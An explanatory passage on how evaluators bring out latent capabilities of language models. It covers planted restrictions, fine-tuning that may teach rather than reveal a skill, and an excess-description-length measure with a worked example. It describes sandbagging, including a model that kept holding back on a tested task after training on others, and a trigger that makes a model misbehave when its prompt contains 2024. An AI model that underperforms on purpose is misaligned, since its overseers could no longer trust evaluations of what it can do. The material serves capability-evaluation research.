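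Redwood recommends testing elicitation methods on models with planted restrictions, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. A method that works on several very different kinds of planted restriction is more likely to work on a natural one. But such a test can only show that a method recovers performance someone has already seen, not whether the model is capable of more than any method has brought out.

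### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out one it already has. Redwood's example is a test of whether a model would misbehave when its prompt contains the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this from a few examples.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by training on different tasks from the ones they test. But a model that holds back selectively may keep doing so on the tested tasks. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training Oak on other tasks had no effect on the task where it was sandbagging. A gain on a different task also doesn't prove that a model was holding back. One model that was not holding back gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on a single coding example.

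Another option is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose adding up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, before it learns from that answer, than the finished model predicts new ones:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

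Suppose two models guess at random on questions with four options, giving the right answer a probability of one quarter, for a loss of 2 bits. After training, both have a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches this loss after a single example, so its total excess loss is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of about 0.95 bits, so its total is about 950 bits. The models had the same accuracy before training and would have similar accuracy afterwards, but the first probably already had most of the ability.

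Experiments support the idea that a little training can bring out much of a model's latent capability. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap it studied. Because so few parameters can't store much of a complicated new skill, most of what the model used must have been in its other weights.

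But a small total doesn't prove that an ability was latent. The rule about the year 2024 is so simple that a model could learn it from very little information. Donoway and colleagues also distinguish gaining an ability from learning the expected answer format, which can produce a sudden early improvement. The measure is most convincing when the skill is complex and the model already knows the answer format.

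Another way to limit what training can teach a model is to train it on its own successful answers, as Wang and colleagues did for secure code. Both approaches require evaluators to train the model and see how its predictions change. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model can do neither, and so can only establish a lower bound on its capability.
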